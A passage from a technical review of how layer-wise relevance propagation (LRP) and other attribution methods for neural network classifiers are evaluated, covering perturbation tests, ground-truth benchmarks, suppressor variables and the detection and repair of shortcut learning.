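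The result can also be read in favor of the test without retraining. All 16 features contain the large shared noise η, so a least-squares model uses 12 of them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore depended on those 12, and the test without retraining detected this. ROAR instead located the information about the label. Dependence is more relevant than label information for explaining one particular network.

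Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, kept the original network and improved how removed pixels are filled in. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to detect. They used it to rank eight attribution methods with and without retraining. The rank correlation between the two was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Retraining therefore changed the rankings little, and ROAD omits it, which saves most of the computation.

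The area between two curves is a correction that needs less computation. In the zebra example, suppose every overwritten region lowers the logit by a further 1 just because the image looks odd. Map A's AOPC rises from 6.6 to 8.6 and a random order's from 5 to 7, although neither order has improved. The gap between map A's two curves stays at 3.2. The effect of the odd-looking image cancels only if it is equally large in both runs, which is doubtful when one run overwrites parts of the animal and the other overwrites parts of the sky.

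### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They took finished maps and smoothed them, without consulting the image or the network. Such processing cannot add information about the network. If A is the map, Ã the smoothed map, X the image and Z the choice of network and explanation method, the data processing inequality gives

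I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A test of faithfulness should therefore not systematically prefer the smoothed maps, but both tests did. The table counts the comparisons in which smoothing improved the score, over three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels.

| Test | Gaussian blur | Maximum filter |
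|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts record only the direction of the change, and some of the gains were small. The likely cause is the shape of the removed region. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. Both choices were random, so neither contains information about a network. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels from which the missing ones can be guessed, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

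Song and colleagues also prove that ROAR can give a useless map a perfect score. In their example, an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The original map ranks either the first or the second pixel highest, depending on a variable Z. The processing step then always ranks the first pixel highest. The new map contains no information about Z, but it gets a perfect score because removing its top pixel deletes all information about the label.

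LRP was not among their methods either, but its rules differ greatly in smoothness. LRP-0 scatters relevance with alternating signs over neighbouring pixels, whereas the flat rule spreads it evenly. Some of the advantage of smooth composites in pixel-removal tests may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Tests that overwrite fixed squares, as Samek and colleagues did, should be less affected by this because every method removes whole squares, although the squares can still cluster more for one method than for another.

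### Different measures, different winners

Even a perfect fill-in would leave open what to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break a faithfulness measure into three components:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which one runs the model.
- The assessment determines which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour.
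- The aggregation combines the assessments into one number.

AOPC overwrites the top 0, 1, 2 and more regions of an image (the comparisons), measures how far the score falls each time (the assessment), and takes the mean (the aggregation). Shanklin and colleagues put eight measures into this form. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

They then prove that three of the measures can contradict each other. Infidelity compares the change that a map predicts for each small alteration with the actual change. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when the top features are removed. The example has four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, but the features interact, so the effect of removing two is not the sum of their separate effects. The last column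 adds the AOPC, calculated from the same scores.

| Relevance of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency, top two (lower) | Comprehensiveness, top two (higher) | AOPC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 11.6 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 12.2 |

Each of the three maps scores best on one of the first three measures. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1. It also scores best on AOPC, even though AOPC uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness, because AOPC includes the removal of one feature, where the first map is far ahead. The example was constructed for a proof, so it doesn't show how often the ranking of real methods changes between measures, or where LRP would rank.

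Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because each number correctly measures a different quantity. They think the intended use must determine which quantity one needs, since the word "faithful" does not. Their main example is the notice that an American lender must send after refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would help the applicant most, because it would remove the full 4.

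LRP divides a classifier's score among the input pixels, but most of the evidence for it comes from tests that remove parts of the image. A high AOPC is good evidence that the score depends on the regions the map ranks first, which is nearly enough to establish whether a classifier relies on a watermark. Reporting that the watermark supplied 30% of the score requires a measure based on the sizes of the relevances, which AOPC does not use.

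### Choosing the rules with the test score

Choosing LRP's rules with the same test used to compare it with other methods can inflate its score. If several composites are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent random errors, the higher of two scores will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of 100 by 2.5.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, the study that used one test for both jobs, removed genes from the input of its transformers in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. It then measured the area between the two curves of the predicted cell type's logit. The table gives the scores for identifying cell types. AH and AttnLRP are two ways of passing relevance through a transformer's attention layers, and attention rollout combines the attention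 weights of all layers.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AH | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

The study mentions no separate set of cells for choosing the rules in this task. This is less of a problem because even the worse of the two LRP variants beats every other method on all three models. On Gemma 2 and scGPT, LRP's lead is too large for the choice between variants to explain. On Pythia, the worse variant leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.038 and the better one by 0.123, so about two thirds of the reported lead comes from the choice of rule.

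The study was more careful with its second task, predicting how cells respond when a gene is altered, because it ranked the genes using relevance from an independent set of cells. The choice of rule hardly affected the rankings. Replacing AttnLRP with AH in one part of the model gave rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.999 for relevance from the same cell and 0.946 for relevance from all the cells in the input.

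## Does LRP find the right pixels when the right answer is known?

Perturbation tests can show that one map is better than another, but not how close either is to a correct one. To measure that, one needs a problem simple enough that the correct map can be worked out by hand. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used a linear model with two inputs, which one can think of as pixels:

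x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Both pixels contain the same noise, so the model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the pixels are 6 and 5, and the output is 1. LRP-0 multiplies each pixel by its weight, which gives relevances of 6 and −5. These sum to the output, as they should, but pixel 2 gets a relevance five times the size of the output even though it contains no signal.

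Pixel 2's relevance of −5 correctly describes how the model uses that pixel, since setting it to zero raises the output by 5, from 1 to 6. But the relevance would mislead someone trying to locate the signal, because pixel 2 alone has no relation to the signal.

Kindermans and colleagues want the map to show the signal, so for them the correct answer is (1, 0). The weights alone can't provide it, because they mostly reflect what the model has to cancel. Their method, PatternAttribution, therefore uses the training data to estimate how each input varies with a neuron's output y:

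a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, a = (1, 0), because pixel 1 rises one for one with the output and pixel 2 doesn't vary with it. In the backward pass, PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the weight times the matching entry of a. In deep Taylor terms, it takes the noise, (5, 5), as the root point.

The table shows each rule's result for a signal of 1 with noise of 5 and of −5. Pixels can be negative here, so the z+ row uses only positive contributions, whatever the sign of the weight.

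| Rule | Pixels (6, 5) | Pixels (−4, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, −5) | (−4, 5) |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| w² | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The z+ rule finds the signal in the first case only because the noise happens to be positive. In the second case, it assigns all the relevance to pixel 2, which has no signal. Subtracting another class's relevance doesn't help. If a second class has the logit x₂ − x₁, SGLRP still peaks on pixel 2 in the second case.

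Kindermans and colleagues found signs of the same cancellation in VGG-16. For each neuron, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the input and checked how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction removed little more of the information about the output than using a random direction, while directions learned from data removed much more. Removing image patches in the order PatternAttribution ranked them also lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin over LRP-0. This patch-removal result is weaker support than it looks, because the test measures what the network uses, and LRP-0 was already right in that sense.

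### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the answer, but it improves the prediction because it is related to another input that has one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could be suppressors.

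Haufe and colleagues had warned in 2014 that the weights of linear models in brain imaging can highlight suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how far the problem extends. They gave the two inputs noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio

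w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is about as large as the informative input's. In other cases it is more than twice as large, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs does not rule out suppressors.

Most of the analysed methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, gave the suppressor some importance. So did pixel flipping, the removal procedure behind AOPC, because the classifier predicts worse without the suppressor. The methods that gave it zero importance all used correlations in the training data. The result for deep Taylor decomposition depends on the root point, and the version that gives zero is PatternAttribution.

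Wilming and colleagues count these results as errors because they define an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the answer. They call the definition tentative, and it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two pixels is bright, and each pixel is bright half the time, independently of the other. The two pixels together determine the class, even though neither is associated with it on its own.

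The definition suits a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model, such as which brain region is related to a disease, but it is much less suited to auditing the model. If a faulty sensor made the noise in x₂ differ from the noise in x₁, the output would be wrong, and only a map that gives x₂ relevance would have shown the risk beforehand. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes a similar distinction for physical systems. It recommends LRP more for checking which variables a network relies on than for diagnosing how unstable the system is.

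*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is an image benchmark with suppressors. The class depends on a small, Tetris-like shape made of four blocks, and the rest of the image is noise. In one version the noise is smoothed, so background pixels near the shape share some of its noise, and a classifier can use them to subtract that noise. Popular explanation methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors. But a classifier that subtracts the noise depends on those background pixels, and a map that faithfully marks them scores lower.

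*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and adds brain scans with artificial lesions. It tunes each explanation method on one part of the data and tests it on another, which is rare in this literature.

### Questions about a picture

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) avoids much of the ambiguity by using questions about computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the sphere should receive the relevance. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions that may involve comparing or counting several objects.

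The model is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers process the image, and a recurrent network encodes the question. The model then combines the question with every pair of positions in the last feature map, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly and 93.3% of the complex ones.

Arras and colleagues used two measures:

- Mass accuracy is the share of the map's relevance that falls on the target object.
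- Rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and gives the share of them that lie on the object.

The table gives averages over correctly answered questions. For complex questions, the targets are the objects that have to be singled out to answer the question, and counting questions are excluded.

| Method | Mass, simple | Rank, simple | Mass, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+, bounded-input first layer) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
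| z+ throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

LRP's large lead comes from the same redistribution rules that Iwana and colleagues used for SGLRP. On simple questions, 96% of the relevance fell on some object, so most of the relevance that missed the target fell on other objects rather than the background.

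The researchers chose each method's settings on the simple questions, without a separate test set. These choices greatly affected the scores. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 with its usual black reference image, and LRP did very poorly with the ε rule in every layer. They then kept the chosen settings for the complex questions, where LRP scored almost as well as on the simple ones, so tuning alone doesn't explain its lead. Someone applying LRP to a new network without a benchmark to tune on might still pick the wrong rule.

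The mass scores also somewhat overstate how much of the relevance falls on the target. The benchmark requires maps without negative values, and the best-scoring conversion squares the relevances. If a target pixel has a relevance of 3 and a background pixel has 1, the target's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after it. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the answer's logit was assigned to the object.

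Arras and colleagues checked whether the network used the target object by testing LRP on questions about colour, which the network can answer only by looking at that object. For questions about shape, it could also have used the shadows, which the target area leaves out. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on the colour questions, hardly different from 0.85 for all simple questions.

The ranking contradicts the randomisation tests, in which the gradient map and Grad-CAM did well and Guided Backpropagation did badly. Arras and colleagues suspect that a test with random weights is too different from the actual prediction. But the two tests also measure different things, and Sixt and Landgraf's maps for this kind of network highlighted the right object without explaining the answer. Grad-CAM's poor score is partly due to its low resolution, since its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 for objects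 of more than 1,000 pixels.

### Photographs that cannot affect the score

The grid tests use real photographs and ordinary classifiers. In the version with four connected photographs, all four can influence every class score. If two show dogs of different breeds, relevance on the "wrong" dog may be correct, because the network may use features that both dogs share.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) removed this ambiguity by passing each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and connecting each class score to only one photograph. Any relevance assigned to the other three is then certainly wrong. They deliberately included two photographs of the same class. Grad-CAM highlighted both, because averaging gradients over the whole grid removes the information about which one produced the score.

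In the journal version, Rao and colleagues added LRP and tested it on VGG19 and ResNet-152, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. LRP, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all put almost no relevance on the disconnected photographs. This is easy for backward methods, since a connection with a weight of zero passes nothing back. The test also doesn't measure whether a method highlights the right details inside the connected photograph.

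Rao and colleagues then showed that the z+ rule can fail even this test. They inserted a layer that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, if the right photograph contributes 4 to a neuron and the activations of the other three add up to 100, the new layer sends the neuron both +100 and −100, so its sum is still 4. The z+ rule ignores the −100 and divides the relevance between the right photograph and the other three in the ratio 4 to 100. This gives 96% of the relevance to photographs that cannot affect the score. In VGG19, nearly all the relevance moved to those photographs. LRP-0 would avoid this error, because the relevances of 100 and −100 cancel when they reach the shared activations.

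Such a layer is contrived, but x₁ − x₂ shows why a trained network might learn something similar on a smaller scale. Subtracting one large quantity from another is a good way to remove noise, and the z+ rule accounts for only the positive term.

On the connected grid, composites with larger γ did well, but those with γ of 0.01 or less located the right photograph poorly at the pixels. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign of the relevance. When only positive contributions count, relevance keeps the sign it had at the last convolutional layer, so a map that is correct at that layer stays correct at the pixels. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the map reflects what the lower layers computed.

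LRP-0 can localise poorly and still carry information about the class. Gradient×Input localised poorly at the input pixels of VGG19, but blurring its maps improved them greatly by averaging out the noise that hid this information. In a picture of a dog and a wolf, a blur 129 pixels wide left positive relevance only on the dog. The same blur didn't help on ResNet-152 or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation.

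### Sea temperatures and frames

CLEVR-XAI and the grids check whether relevance is in the right place. Two benchmarks from climate research also check its sign and size. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. The quantity to predict is a sum with one term per point:

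y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a different piecewise linear function that equals zero when the temperature is average. The correct relevance of a point is its term in the sum. A fully connected network with six hidden layers explained 99% of the variance in y.

Over 100,000 test maps, LRP-0's relevances correlated with the correct ones at about 0.8 on average, the same as Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The plain gradient's correlation was near zero. The z+ rule did worse than LRP-0 even when the comparison ignored signs. In one example, the whole Atlantic had lowered the prediction, but the z+ map showed it as positive evidence, the same error that the rule makes on pixel 2 of the three-pixel network. On a linear model, the rule marked only the points with positive contributions. It mixes signs once the model has hidden layers.

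Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a similar test for a convolutional network. Its images contain circular and square frames, and the network classifies each image by which kind covers more pixels. With a blank image as the reference, every pixel of a square frame is evidence for "square" and every pixel of a circular frame is evidence against it. The network has three convolutional layers and was right more than 99% of the time.

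| Method | Approximate correlation with the correct map |
|---|---|
| Composite (LRP-0 in fully connected layers, z+ in convolutions) | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| LRP-0, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| z+ throughout | 0.1–0.2 |

These figures come from a few example images, but the composite also ranked first and z+ last over many samples. The z+ map showed every frame in the right place but gave them all the same sign. When the researchers explained the rejected class, whose logit was negative, all the frames turned negative.

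The z+ rule did best in CLEVR-XAI and worst here, mainly because CLEVR-XAI discards the sign before scoring. The rule is a good choice for finding the relevant object, but it is close to useless for determining whether the object counted for or against the class, where a composite is much better.

The second study also exposed a weakness in most LRP rules, which give no relevance to a pixel with a value of zero. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, which changed the frame pixels from 1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the network's outputs the same. The LRP-0, z+ and composite maps changed completely and mostly showed the outlines of the frames. Only the composite with the flat rule was unaffected. In climate data, converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius could have the same effect.

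### From synthetic tasks to photographs

The ground truth in these benchmarks is based on the task, so it may not match how the network solves it. For example, a network could compare the frames by their corners and sizes without giving each pixel equal weight. Its outputs would be right, but a faithful map of what it used would differ from the ground-truth map. High accuracy makes large differences less likely but doesn't rule them out.

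Depth is a bigger obstacle. The frame network has three convolutional layers and the CLEVR network four, while VGG-16 has thirteen. When Mamalakis and colleagues moved to a network with eight convolutional layers, which counts atmospheric rivers (long bands of water vapour) in climate simulations, LRP-0's maps became too noisy to support any firm conclusion. With the z+ rule, by contrast, maps for different classes become more alike as layers are added.

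The CLEVR network also differs from a photograph classifier in how it selects an object. Arras and colleagues point out that the question changes the CLEVR network's hidden activations, whereas an ImageNet network detects the same features regardless of the class being explained and separates the classes only at the end. They conclude that it may be unrealistic to expect class-discriminative maps from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A score of 0.85 on CLEVR-XAI is therefore no evidence that the same rules would separate a zebra from an elephant. The connected grids are better evidence of this because they use real photographs and standard networks, but they only show that the relevance is in the right quarter of the image.

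The benchmark *Feature salience* (2026) tested the ε and αβ rules, three other methods and two baselines that don't use the model, on images with and without watermarks and on darker and brighter images. It concluded that salience drives explanations, rather than how informative a feature is for the task. A bright spot on an LRP map may therefore partly reflect how much that part of the image stands out.

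CLEVR-XAI, the grid tests and the two climate benchmarks did not test CLRP or SGLRP. The connected grid would be the natural place to test them, because its four classes compete directly for probability. However, it counts only positive relevance, so it would not penalise SGLRP for removing relevance from most of the target object, as long as the remaining positive relevance was in the right photograph.

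## Has LRP exposed faulty reasoning, and can its maps mislead?

In a benchmark, researchers plant the right answer and check whether a map finds it, but someone inspecting a real classifier usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues describe LRP's best-known success with a real classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

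### The horse and the source tag

They compared two classifiers on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a Fisher-vector model, an older, non-neural classifier. It describes small patches of the image, summarises these descriptions for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network, trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision (a score for ranking the right images first) of 72.1%, against 60.0% for the Fisher-vector model, but the two were almost level for "horse", at 81.6% and 80.5%.

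In the LRP maps for "horse", the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector model's lay mostly on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this copyright tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing. The test photographs had the tag too, so the problem did not show in the test score.

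Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model classified the car as a horse.

This check makes the case convincing because it doesn't depend on LRP being right. It also matters for the network, whose maps came from the α2β1 rule in every layer. Such maps hardly change with the class being explained, so relevance on the horse and rider is by itself weak evidence that the network didn't need the tag. The steady prediction without the tag is much better evidence.

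Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that only the Fisher-vector model relied on the tag because it summarises each part of the image separately, which makes it easy to exploit a cue that always sits in the same corner. They also suggest that the small size of PASCAL VOC mattered, since the network already had filters from the much larger ImageNet. The Fisher-vector model also recognised boats mainly by the water below them. Given a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", while the wreck's outline still contributed to the network's score for "boat".

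### Sorting maps by computer

Nobody can look at thousands of maps carefully. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which the same paper introduced, therefore sorts them into groups first:

1. Compute the LRP map of every image in a category.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Find groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the outside.

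Step 4 uses a matrix W of the link strengths between maps and a diagonal matrix D of each map's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W is the number of completely separate groups. For example, if four maps form two separate pairs, each linked with strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

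SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's "horse" maps. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. The other two contained the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The network's "horse" maps formed a single group.

SpRAy did find a fault in how the network classified aeroplanes. The network took only square images, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge. For an aeroplane in the sky, this produced blue strips at the top and bottom, and in one group of maps the relevance lay on these strips. An earlier inspection by eye had missed this. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score sharply, and sky-blue strips raised it for photographs without an aeroplane. The network did not depend mainly on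 the strips, but this is a clearer example than the horse of LRP exposing a shortcut in a convolutional network.

### Where, but not what

The "horse" map showed that the corner mattered, but a person had to recognise the copyright tag there. Working out which property mattered is easy with a tag and much harder when several properties share the same pixels, such as an object's colour and texture.

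Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, ran into this problem with brain recordings. They applied a version of LRP for transformers to a model that predicts from scalp electrodes which fist a person is moving or imagining moving. Most training runs did little better than chance on new people, and in many of these the relevance lay around the eyes. The cues had appeared on the left or right of a screen, so the model had probably learned from eye movements. In a run that reached 75% accuracy, the relevance lay further back, at the sides of the head, as one might expect for hand movements. But the outermost of these electrodes are closer to brain areas linked to eye movements than to those linked to the hand, so the map can't settle which signal the model used.

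Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is designed to separate such signals. Achtibat and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. A channel in a deep layer (one filter's feature map) often responds to something a person can recognise, so CRP runs the usual backward pass but lets relevance through only the chosen channels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of separate maps for "mouth" and "watermark" in a network that detects smiles.

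In the three-pixel network, the channels are filter A, which responds to darkening, and filter B, which responds to brightness. With LRP-0, the relevance splits like this:

| Relevance passing through | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Filter B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Both (the ordinary map) | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

The split shows that pixel 2's brightness counted for the class but counted more strongly against it by weakening the contrast with pixel 1.

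Channels in a trained network have no labels. To interpret one, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it received the most relevance, and a person works out what those images have in common. This can fail if a channel responds to several unrelated things. CRP also has the weaknesses of the redistribution rules it uses. Where z+ maps have converged, for example, the split by channel may show what the network detected at a position but not why it chose the class.

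### Repairing a classifier that uses a shortcut

Delzer and Bender's study, from April 2026, asks whether one can use such findings to repair a network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, each with two classes and a misleading cue:

- Squares: artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class. The cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: faces that are smiling or not. The cue is how opaque an added watermark is.
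- CelebA Blond: faces with blond or other hair. The cue is gender.
- Camelyon17: tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The cue is the colour cast of the hospital's images.
- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The cue is their size.

The conditions were deliberately hard. Apart from Follicles, each dataset had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of these images, which left ten exceptions per class, eight for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric versions, the cue was misleading in only one of the classes. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue in the test images was 51.1%, about what using only the background would give.

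The study compared five corrections:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the combinations it gets wrong most.
- P-ClArC removes the direction in a hidden layer that encodes the cue.
- RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed too. The images whose class stayed the same go into the training set.

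The table gives the uncorrected network's average accuracy (%) over the four combinations and the change from each correction in percentage points. For these results, the first four methods were given information on which images had the cue.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
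| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
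| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine but did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, and CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network already classified almost perfectly.

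Delzer and Bender used LRP to supply information about the cue when nobody had provided it. They ran SpRAy on CRP relevances, mostly from deep layers, and used the resulting groups as labels. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, with almost perfect labels for Squares and none for CelebA Blond. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels reached only 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. The best method overall, CFKD, needs no such labels and so doesn't use LRP.

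Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost always failed. Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same groups. The clarity of the maps also didn't reliably predict the quality of the groups. Clear maps of the faces often gave poor groups, while poor-looking maps of the squares gave good ones.

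Some groups corresponded to patterns that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images or the background colour behind the faces. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions, although SpRAy is meant to find such unsuspected patterns. They had no labels for these patterns, so they couldn't measure how much the networks relied on them.

### Faults that nobody suspects

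In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether maps reveal four kinds of fault. Their 15 attribution methods included two versions of LRP, one using the ε rule and the other a ready-made composite with the flat rule.

For the first fault, they trained a small convolutional network on birds in front of the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It could then classify 97% of empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog". The maps highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the background, the ε rule's maps had an SSIM of 0.65 and the composite's had 0.69, close to the best score of 0.70.

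The maps were much less useful for the other faults:

- Wrong labels: after the researchers had swapped 10% of the training labels, the maps of mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods.
- Lost weights: the composite's maps of VGG-16 hardly changed when the upper layers became random, as one would expect from rank-1 convergence.
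- Unfamiliar images: for pictures of clothing, the ε rule's maps from a network trained on handwritten digits resembled those from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.77. The rank correlation was only 0.01, so the similarity lay in the overall look and not in which pixels ranked highest.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for sale. Those who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave the classifier that relied on backgrounds a median of 2 and the normal one a median of 4. Those who saw Integrated Gradients maps gave both a median of 3. When classifiers had other faults, participants rejected them mainly because their predictions were wrong, and paid little attention to the maps. Participants did not see LRP maps. According to the same paper, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested LRP with people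 and found that it improved their understanding of an image classifier but was of limited help in predicting its output on new images.

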